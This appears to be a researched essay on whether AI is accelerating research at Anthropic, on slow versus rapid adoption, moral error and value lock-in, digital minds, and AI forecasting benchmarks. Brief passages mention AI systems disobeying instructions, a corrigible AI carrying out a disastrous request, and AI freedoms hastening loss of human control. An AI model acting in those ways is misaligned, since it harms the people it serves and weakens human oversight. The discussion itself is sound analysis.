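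Employees perceive a much bigger change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company's measured progress only doubled. People may overrate their own productivity, but both figures could also be roughly right. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-year project, with coding in place of thinking.

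Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dangerous acceleration, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a year with twice the progress otherwise expected, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

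On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the announcement was about where the research is heading. But Zinner points out that Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Readers therefore cannot test the forecast, although it comes from the people with the most information.

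In an October filing, Anthropic also warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. Test scores show an acceleration late, because the research behind a new model is over by the time the model scores well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similar view of an earlier period. It thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, although Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. If a company with full access to its own data can notice such a change late, a legislature will probably notice it even later.

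A doubled pace of AI progress at one company is far short of a tenfold pace of technology everywhere. It matters mostly because it may be an early sign of a "software feedback loop", in which AI systems improve AI software, which improves the next systems, and so on. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a loop would drive accelerating progress. For the loop to keep going, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. If one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation multiplies performance by only 1.5, the acceleration fades.

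A single observed doubling could come from either a feedback loop or a temporary burst. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers are not confident in this conclusion and changed their minds several times as they learned more.

METR's assessment does not measure invention outside AI, such as in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that finding these by experiment would in some ways have taken researchers millions of years of work. But a predicted structure is only one input to a new drug, which must still go through trials. Such cases show that AI can greatly speed up particular steps, though they are weaker evidence that invention as a whole has sped up.

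### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society over decades and think people and institutions can stay in control while it does. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

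They separate four stages: inventing new AI methods, building useful products, people and firms deciding to use them, and the wider spread that comes when organisations change how they work. Methods can advance very fast without the later stages keeping up. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings, rearranged production and retrained their workers.

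Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used American hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Such failures make hospitals cautious, as do regulation and legal liability. Developers of self-driving cars spent years collecting safety data on real roads because more computing could not fully replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust test scores as a guide to usefulness. A model may pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's job consists largely of things the exam doesn't test.

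If they are right, people will have much longer to correct mistakes than MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. People would discover each fault while few of them depended on the product, and trial and error would work for most products. The remedy would be to make society more resilient to surprises, so that it needs less foresight.

History gives some reason to doubt that people would make good use of the extra time that slow adoption gives them to investigate harms. With leaded petrol, the US government left the investigation to the manufacturer.

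AI could also make its own adoption easier, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records or draft training material for the staff. It is unclear how much this will matter, and it would do little about liability law or a hospital's reluctance to trust a new tool.

### What the economic figures show

So far, the economic evidence mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) is a review by Federal Reserve staff, with most of its analysis from June 2026. They found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effect on productivity appeared small. American productivity growth had picked up, but the likely causes predated the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images.

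Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom included. These estimates measure the effect of spending by companies and shareholders, which would occur even if the finished data centres were useless. They are small mainly because companies import most of the equipment. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

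Some sceptics expect the effect to stay modest. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), an Oxford researcher argues that manufacturing, law and banking make up only about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, and that AI will do little for productivity in care work, construction or hospitality. Even if AI doubled productivity in that 20 per cent, total output would rise by only a fifth. The arithmetic is right, but that would be a substantial gain. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American growth of about 2 per cent. Growth would still fall far short of the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted.

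AI companies' revenues give a different impression. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers seldom increase their spending that fast on something they do not use. However, part of the acceleration occurred because Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI and made up more of the total each year. Revenue also does not measure how far customers have reorganised their work around AI.

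The evidence shows that AI research is accelerating, at least at Anthropic, and that AI use is growing quickly, but it does not yet show a general acceleration across the economy. This is roughly the pattern we would expect early in an intelligence explosion, because AI companies are the keenest users of their own products and can speed up their research without waiting for industries such as healthcare and construction. Weak productivity figures are evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they are much weaker evidence about what AI laboratories may invent in the next few years.

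### Inventions that need few users

Slow adoption protects against some types of harm more than others. Cars, leaded petrol and CFCs did most of their damage because millions of people used them. For such technologies, slow adoption limits the harm and gives people a chance to foresee it.

Other technologies can have large effects without spreading through the economy, because one owner is enough. The US government set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build the atomic bomb and bombed Hiroshima three years later. Hardly anyone outside the project could consider the consequences beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about several possible inventions of this type, including new biological weapons and swarms of armed drones. A government could deploy drone swarms before most of the country's firms had decided whether to buy an AI system for accounting.

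Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the AI models. Email filters, for example, stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Such defences work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones, and somebody has to build them in advance. States that develop new weapons are harder to stop this way. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures, so their case for gradual adaptation does not extend to it.

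## Why might people misjudge what their own values imply?

People use concepts and rules they learned in familiar situations to judge whether a technology's effects are good, but a new technology can create a situation that the rules do not fit. Adopting it slowly gives people time to learn what it does, and a good forecast can help them learn this sooner, but they still have to judge whether the effects are good.

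In a comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that humans "don't generalize well out of distribution, especially on moral questions". In machine learning, "out of distribution" describes inputs unlike those a program was trained on. For example, a program that learned to recognise animals from daylight photographs may fail on photographs taken at night. Shah's point was that people's moral training has similar limits, and that progress keeps putting people in situations their training didn't cover.

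When mechanical ventilators came into use, doctors had to reconsider what counted as death, as Danaher and Sætra (2023) recount in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*. Before then, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function normally stopped at about the same time, so the idea of death worked well without anyone having to say which one separated life from death. A ventilator could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working. Doctors knew the medical facts, but they still had to decide whether such a patient was dead, and whether they could keep the body going to preserve its organs for transplant. Most ethicists eventually accepted keeping the body going for this purpose, preferably with the patient's prior consent, and doctors adopted a new concept, brain death.

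Some philosophers raise a broader doubt, known as evolutionary debunking. They argue that if natural selection shaped people's moral judgements because those judgements helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, we have less reason to think they are true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that this makes it harder even to say what aligning AI with human values would mean. But one can reject debunking and still accept Shah's point, because judgements that are reliable in ordinary life may be unreliable outside it.

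### Minds that can be copied

Digital minds would be AI systems, or other software, with experiences and interests of their own. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nobody knows the criteria for consciousness, so companies will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they are sentient. Even if scientists solved this problem and found that some of the systems were conscious, people would still not know how to treat these digital minds.

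If digital minds matter morally, it seems that they should have political representation, and the obvious rule is one mind, one vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this rule would give most of the power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. If a country had 100 million human voters and one digital citizen that doubled its number of copies every day, the copies would outnumber the humans after 27 days and could win any vote on whether to change the rule.

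"One person, one vote" treats people as equals, gives weight to everyone's interests and combines many separate judgements. It can do all this among humans because they cannot multiply at will. A child takes about 18 years to reach voting age and may well disagree with its parents.

These purposes conflict when minds can be copied. Giving each family of copies one vote would prevent the takeover, but a copy that had lived apart for ten years and formed its own views would have no vote of its own. Dividing the original's vote among its copies would shrink every copy's share whenever one of them made another. A legal limit on copying would keep the numbers down, but whoever set it would decide which minds may exist. People could not settle which of these drawbacks to accept by learning more about how the minds work.

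Death raises similar problems. When a human dies, the person's experiences, memories and plans all end for good. For software, they can end separately.

| Event | What ends | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| An operator stops the program but keeps the file | Experience, at least for now | Memories and character, in storage |
| An operator deletes one of two copies a second after the split | One stream of experience | A nearly identical mind |
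| An operator deletes one of two copies after a year apart | One stream of experience and a year of its memories | A mind with the same past up to the split |
| A fault destroys the only copy, and an operator restores last year's backup | A year of memories | An earlier version of the mind |

If the law counted deleting any copy of a mind as killing, a firm that ran a thousand copies for an afternoon and kept one would have killed 999 minds. If the law allowed deleting any copy as long as another was still running, an owner could erase a mind that had spent years building a life of its own. Most people have no settled intuition about the cases in between, because no human has ever faced them.

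Asking AI systems what they want may not help either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build AI companions that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. Companies will also have reasons to train AI systems to prefer servitude or to deny that they are sentient, even if they are. People could err in either direction. Granting AI systems freedoms could speed up a loss of human control, while denying them freedoms could lead to something like factory farming, in which people create vast numbers of animals and breed them for rapid growth.

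### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

For Dai, who is known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, questions like these are part of a much larger set. He argues that a good long-term future seems to depend on right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. In his 2019 essay he listed five ways in which this could work out, assuming that nothing else went wrong with AI:

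1. People solve the important problems beforehand and build the answers into AI systems.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, which Dai calls solving "metaphilosophy". They build that understanding into AI systems, which then solve the problems.
3. AI systems learn to do philosophy from people, or simulate people doing it.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space. People then think for thousands or millions of years, perhaps with AI's help.
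5. AI systems are "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction from their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and their AI systems keep them safe, and secure them a fair share of resources, until they find the answers. Nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

Dai thinks it would be hard to get through any of these without something going wrong, because of competition, the difficulty of coordination and people's weaknesses. For instance, any country that secretly broke a worldwide halt would gain an advantage. Corrigible AI systems might carry out a disastrous request before anyone understood why it was disastrous.

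Dai told a commenter that people would probably need at least a hundred years of reflection to understand what their values imply. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he explains why he expects slow progress on two problems that AI makes pressing. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require a good understanding of consciousness, and defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which he thinks could take several decades or more. If he is right, people could not finish this work during a decade of very rapid technological change unless something sped up the thinking too.

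One commenter objected that lists of the only possible ways to succeed usually show a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never called his list complete, and that when people keep looking for an easy solution and find none, this is some evidence that the problem is hard. That evidence is weak here because hardly anyone had looked. Shah thought the problem seemed real and also said that almost nobody was working on it. He was most hopeful about corrigible AI because he expected enough of its overseers to care about getting the answers right. Much then depends on whether AI systems can do philosophy well or would distort their users' values.

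### Problems that leaders do not recognise

Dai later offered an explanation for this neglect in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI system while the problem looks unsolved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release the system anyway. Researchers and funders also tend to overlook illegible problems.

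If this is right, solving a legible problem can do harm. Suppose leaders are holding back a powerful system because it sometimes disobeys instructions, and nobody has asked what its users should be allowed to do to digital minds. If engineers fix the disobedience, the system will be released sooner, leaving less time for the other question. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. His list of candidates, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger of catastrophic philosophical errors after AI matches human abilities.

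Dai acknowledges one counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve a legible problem first to gain the knowledge and skill they need for a less legible one. Leaders may also go ahead despite a danger they understand perfectly well, as the makers of leaded petrol did. And a worry may be obscure because it is mistaken. Outsiders can't easily tell a neglected problem from an imaginary one, so Dai's idea is a reason to examine unfamiliar worries but not to believe them.

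### Could a moral catastrophe already be under way?

People may also be doing great wrong now without recognising it. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that this is probably true of modern Western societies. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible, as with slavery and the Holocaust.

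Williams starts from history. Nearly every past society did things that people now find monstrous, and many of those responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it naive to assume that his own generation is the first without such blind spots, especially since his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

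His other argument is about probability. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident, for each of 15 practices, that it is not catastrophically wrong. The practices might include imprisonment, abortion law and the treatment of the world's poor. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

*0.95^15 ≈ 0.46*

The chance of at least one catastrophic mistake is about 54 per cent, even though the person has good reason to be confident about each practice on its own.

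Williams chose the numbers for illustration and thinks they understate the danger, because the real list is longer and some possible mistakes exclude each other. A country may be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, for example, but not both. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the chance that one of them was real would rise to 75 per cent. But the chance falls if mistakes tend to occur together, for instance because they rest on the same faulty principle. If either all 15 were real or none were, the chance would be 5 per cent. Williams also assumes that there are moral truths that a whole society can get wrong. Readers who reject this can still ask whether people are doing things that they would condemn if they thought harder about their own principles.

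One of his examples combines factual and moral failure. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a human, and if the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, the slaughter is as bad as killing a million people a year. Scientists might one day work out how conscious pigs are, but they could not settle by experiment whether the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness.

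Even correct answers have no effect if different people hold them and nobody combines them. In another of Williams's examples, a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make a net that doesn't kill them. Dolphins keep dying until someone combines what the three know and convinces the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them. This takes time, even after the philosopher has worked out the moral principle.

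The argument from history is weak because it judges the past by present values. Even if values had only drifted, without improving, each generation would still consider its ancestors immoral. Shah saw the same problem in his own argument that moral progress over the past few centuries had done more good than technological change had done harm. He admitted that if our ancestors' values had become corrupted over time, we would not see it as corruption.

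### When technology changes the values themselves

Technology is one cause of such changes. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, distinguishes a technology's "hard" impacts, such as the damage from an exploding reactor, from its "soft" impacts on people's relationships, norms and aspirations. Soft impacts are especially difficult to evaluate because people need norms to judge whether a technology is desirable, and the technology may change those norms. When the contraceptive pill reached the Netherlands, religious leaders warned that it would undermine sexual morality. Swierstra observes that sexual morality did change, but that most of his readers would not call the change corruption. The religious leaders' forecast was fairly good, but people still disagree about whether the change was bad.

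Danaher and Sætra identify six ways technology changes moral beliefs and practices. It can add options, make choices easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people expect of one another, shift the balance of power between them, and change how they perceive a situation. The ventilator added an option, and washing machines changed expectations, though historians disagree about how. The machines may have freed women to take paid work, or they may have led families to expect cleaner clothes and so kept women busy at home.

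Danaher and Sætra describe what people believe to be right and take no position on whether what is right also changes. A change in values could therefore be an error, a correction or neither. Two of their examples suggest how one might begin to tell which.

Effective contraception cut the yearly risk of pregnancy for couples having regular sex from about 85 per cent to under 5 per cent. One reason for the rule against sex outside marriage had been the harm of unwanted pregnancy, and this reason became weaker as that harm became rarer. People who held the rule for this reason could relax it without caring any less about the welfare of women and children, so the change was legitimate even by their earlier standards. People who based the rule on religious duty could not justify the change in this way, because contraception gave them no reason to think the duty had lapsed.

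The other example is truth. Danaher and Sætra suggest that if fake images and biased feeds make the truth harder to find online, people may turn to things that are easier to get there, such as reassurance or a sense of belonging. People would be settling for a substitute because it takes less effort, without having learned anything that makes truth less important. They might be dismayed if they saw what had happened.

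One test is whether people would still accept their reasons for changing their values if they understood how the change came about. This test is imperfect because the people applying it have already changed. Someone who has come to prefer reassurance to truth may not regret losing the truth. Giving the earlier generation the final say instead would let it reject changes out of prejudice, as slave owners would have rejected abolition. People can compare the two verdicts and the reasons behind each, but sometimes they will not find a neutral judge.

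Swierstra denies that accepting moral change leads to relativism, and recommends "moral resilience", an attitude that is both robust and flexible. People also have some choice about how their morality changes. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that concepts such as "brain death" and "reproductive autonomy" help determine a technology's moral effects. The ventilator forced doctors to reconsider what counts as death, but they didn't have to choose a definition based on the brain.

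### How a mistake could become permanent

Most moral mistakes have not lasted forever. Rulers die, children disagree with their parents, and rival societies try other ways of living. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several technologies that could cause lock-in, a state in which particular values, rules or rulers become very hard to change. Each technology would weaken something that allows change today.

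| What allows change today | What could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them | AI-run armies and bureaucracies that always obey |
| Dissenters can organise in secret | AI surveillance and accurate lie detection |
| A movement's later members drift from its founders' ideas | AI systems that preserve a regime's values and copy them exactly |
| Parties to an agreement can break or renegotiate it | Automatic enforcement with no end date |
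| People and their children change their minds | Technology that alters the brain to protect a belief |
| Competing states put pressure on a badly run one | A single world government |

Some of these technologies would have good uses. For example, countries that could reliably bind themselves to an agreement might get rid of biological weapons. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such an agreement could last even if every party came to regret it.

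In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment to the Constitution, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Congress understandably hoped to prevent a civil war. The states never ratified the amendment. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they should have recognised that they might be wrong.

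Once a mistake is locked in, people can no longer correct it, and moral mistakes are especially prone to lock-in. People who discover that a chemical is poisoning their children want to get rid of it, but people with a mistaken moral conviction may want to make it permanent because they see any future change as decay.

Shah doubts that advanced AI will lock in people's values in this way. In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said he expects AI systems to become more powerful fairly continuously, so he doesn't expect a single moment when one system takes over with its values set. He also sees no need to load all human values into an AI system and let it run. People could have AI systems gather resources and invent things, but decide for themselves how to use the results. When people were unsure what they wanted, the systems could do nothing or follow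 a cautious default.

This is a good answer to the idea that lock-in must come suddenly and by default, but a weaker one to the mechanisms in the table, most of which people could adopt one at a time and on purpose. Gradual progress would give opponents some warning, but it would not stop a government from building a loyal automated army. Shah's argument is also conditional on alignment succeeding, and elsewhere in the same interview he named value lock-in among the things that could still go wrong after researchers solve the technical problem.

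### How much could people lose?

In 2021, Dai and Christiano estimated what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose through failures of deliberation, the thinking and discussion by which they decide what they want and believe. Dai estimated more than half. Christiano guessed about 10 per cent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent from "hard" ones.

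Dai's reasons were mostly about how people come to think well or badly. He thought today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars or grew richer. Christiano hoped to protect deliberation from competition, but Dai feared that those standards would decay without competitive pressure. He argued that people hold beliefs partly to show loyalty or status, so standards of argument can drift as clothing fashions do. New media can also disrupt them unintentionally. He pointed to recent American politics, where people he had considered sensible had become certain of false claims about a stolen election and he could not talk them out of it. Such people might one day ask their AI systems to lock in their beliefs.

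Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of widespread permanent backsliding. Violence and insecure property often seemed essential to the cases where societies had gone badly backwards, whereas he was imagining a world in which people were safe and well off. He thought most of the loss from easy failures would come from people locking in a poor view too early, rather than from being unable to reason their way out of it. Dai's examples are evidence that intelligent people can go wrong for years, but not that they would stay wrong for centuries.

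Neither man derived his figure from data, and their views are closer than their figures are. Even Christiano's total is about a fifth of the future's potential value. He considered the problem roughly as important as AI alignment and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

The figures also depend on what counts as potential value. A commenter on Dai's 2019 essay distinguished a pretty good future from the best possible one. People might secure happy lives for their descendants without solving any deep philosophical problem, and miss only possibilities that few people today have thought of. By Dai's measure, that could still mean losing more than half of the potential value, though hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe. Dai agreed there was a significant chance that a pretty good future would not need hard philosophy, but he thought it unwise to rely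 on that. The commenter came to accept the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as evidence that people were doomed without it.

Well-designed institutions might also reduce the need for people to agree on philosophy. Forethought's *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy* (2026), an interview with Dai, discusses whether a good future requires such agreement or only the right institutions. Religious toleration lets people with incompatible beliefs live side by side, and communities could perhaps each act on their own answers to moral questions in the same way. But toleration works among parties who already recognise each other, so it does not settle whether a digital mind is one of those parties or somebody's property.

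Uncertainty about whether digital minds are conscious also limits the hope for a future that is merely good enough. Humans could live in peace and plenty while billions of digital minds suffered in their service, and the humans might sincerely call that world good. They could avoid this mistake without a finished theory of consciousness by refusing to create minds whose status they could not judge, but companies would then have to give up products that might be both harmless and very profitable.

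## Can AI predict the consequences of new technologies?

AI systems now predict elections, prices and other events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters, and they predict hurricane paths better than any earlier method. Nobody has yet shown that they can predict what a new technology will do to a society over decades. Such a forecast could correct people's factual mistakes about a technology's effects and let them recognize a harm as soon as it begins, but it could not tell them how to treat a copied mind.

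### How to score a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 of them will happen.

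A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless. Suppose it rains on 10 days of a 30-day month. One forecaster gives a one-in-three chance of rain every day. Another gives 80 per cent on ten of the days, eight of which turn out wet, and 10 per cent on the other twenty, two of which turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score captures the difference:

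*Brier score = average of (p − o)²*

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster: 33% | 30 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Second forecaster: 80% | 10 | 8 | 1.60 |
| Second forecaster: 10% | 20 | 2 | 1.80 |

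Dividing by 30 days gives the first forecaster a score of 0.22 and the second a score of 0.11.

### Matching the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with the public and with "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records. In an early ranking, the public's median forecast came second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every AI model. A year later it had fallen to 22nd, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model at that point, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower scores are better).

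The Forecasting Research Institute's later analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extended the trend and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026. AI probably caught up sooner. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters.

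ForecastBench uses two types of question. A computer generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events that call for judgement. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On market questions, they were well behind in April, when the best AI had a Brier score of 0.059 and the superforecasters about 0.039 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, has several language models make forecasts, and uses another model to assess their reasoning and produce a final forecast.

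Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but its objections in *Not So Fast* deserve an answer. The human scores date from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some AI systems may largely be copying what human traders already think. Copying is a good way to forecast an election, but there may be no market price to copy for a question about a technology few people have heard of.

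Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus avoid the problem of old human scores, because professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same questions in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. All the questions resolved within a few months. The table uses Metaculus's scoring rule, under which zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots did worse.

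| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* also reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Taking the median of many bots' forecasts did not help if most of the bots were weak. For example, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring the professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Neither season's results prove that the two sides are equal, since 99 questions are too few to detect a small difference.

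In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch delivers an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. A government could therefore get forecasts on thousands of questions about a new technology for less than it now pays for a handful.

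It is unclear how much further AI can improve at forecasting, because nobody knows how predictable world events are. One older study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues by only 3 to 6 per cent, which could mean there was little left to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, so a small gain there may be impressive. The post gives about a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

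### Why AI forecasts hurricanes well

Google DeepMind's weather model has been even more successful. Up to 6 September 2026, its five-day forecasts of where storms would go were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones. In 2025 its average error in locating a storm three days ahead was 123 km, compared with 151 km for the official forecast and 190 km for the leading European physics model, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). A three-day forecast is now about as good as a two-day forecast from earlier models, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane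 forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

An extra day of warning matters a great deal to people who have to evacuate. Three days before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, physics-based models still predicted it would hit near Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model had predicted Florida from the start.

Hurricane forecasting offers unusually good conditions for an AI model to learn. The developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). The laws that govern the atmosphere are well known and do not change. The model does not solve the equations itself, but an official at the Hurricane Center told AFP that physics-based models had built the baseline on which AI models trained. Feedback is also quick, because the error in a five-day forecast is known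 five days later, and the developers can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. Forecasts also do not affect a hurricane's path.

AI forecasts are less accurate where these conditions are weaker, even within the same storm. The official forecast of Isaias's strength was 20 to 40 per cent more accurate than the AI's. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, says strength is harder to predict because it depends on small-scale processes that instruments observe poorly over the open ocean, and because tiny differences in a storm's initial state may grow until nobody can predict the result, however good the data. Strength can also change quickly, as in September 2026, when Hurricane Polo went from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours.

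Human forecasters are still useful. DeepMind's model had the smallest overall error on the path of Hurricane Lowell, but its forecasts jumped back and forth from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily towards the right answer. Officials need that steadiness when planning an evacuation. Meteorologists also don't know why the model is right when it is, as two of them acknowledge in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). They can accept this because the model has a track record, but a forecaster of new technologies would have no comparable record.

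### Predicting the results of experiments

Most tournament questions are about what will happen. People deciding how to use a technology need to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. The closest test of whether a model can predict this is to have it predict the result of an experiment.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with more than 100,000 participants. In these experiments, researchers had, for example, shown some people a message and measured whether it changed their attitudes. GPT-4 simulated how people of various backgrounds would respond with and without each treatment. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was just as high for studies that were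 unpublished when the model's training ended, so it had not simply memorised the results. But it tended to exaggerate the size of the effects, and it did less well on field experiments, where people have to do something and not just answer a question.

Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models and human experts two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results. The models picked the real one about 81 per cent of the time and the experts about 63 per cent. But choosing between two given results is much easier than thinking of the possible results.

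Both studies used models that are long outdated, so today's systems may well do better. The larger limitation is that the experiments measured how individuals responded over minutes or weeks, while everyone else's life went on as before. A city can't run an experiment to see how family life changes when everybody has an AI companion for 20 years, so the models have no such results to learn from.

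### Why new technologies are harder

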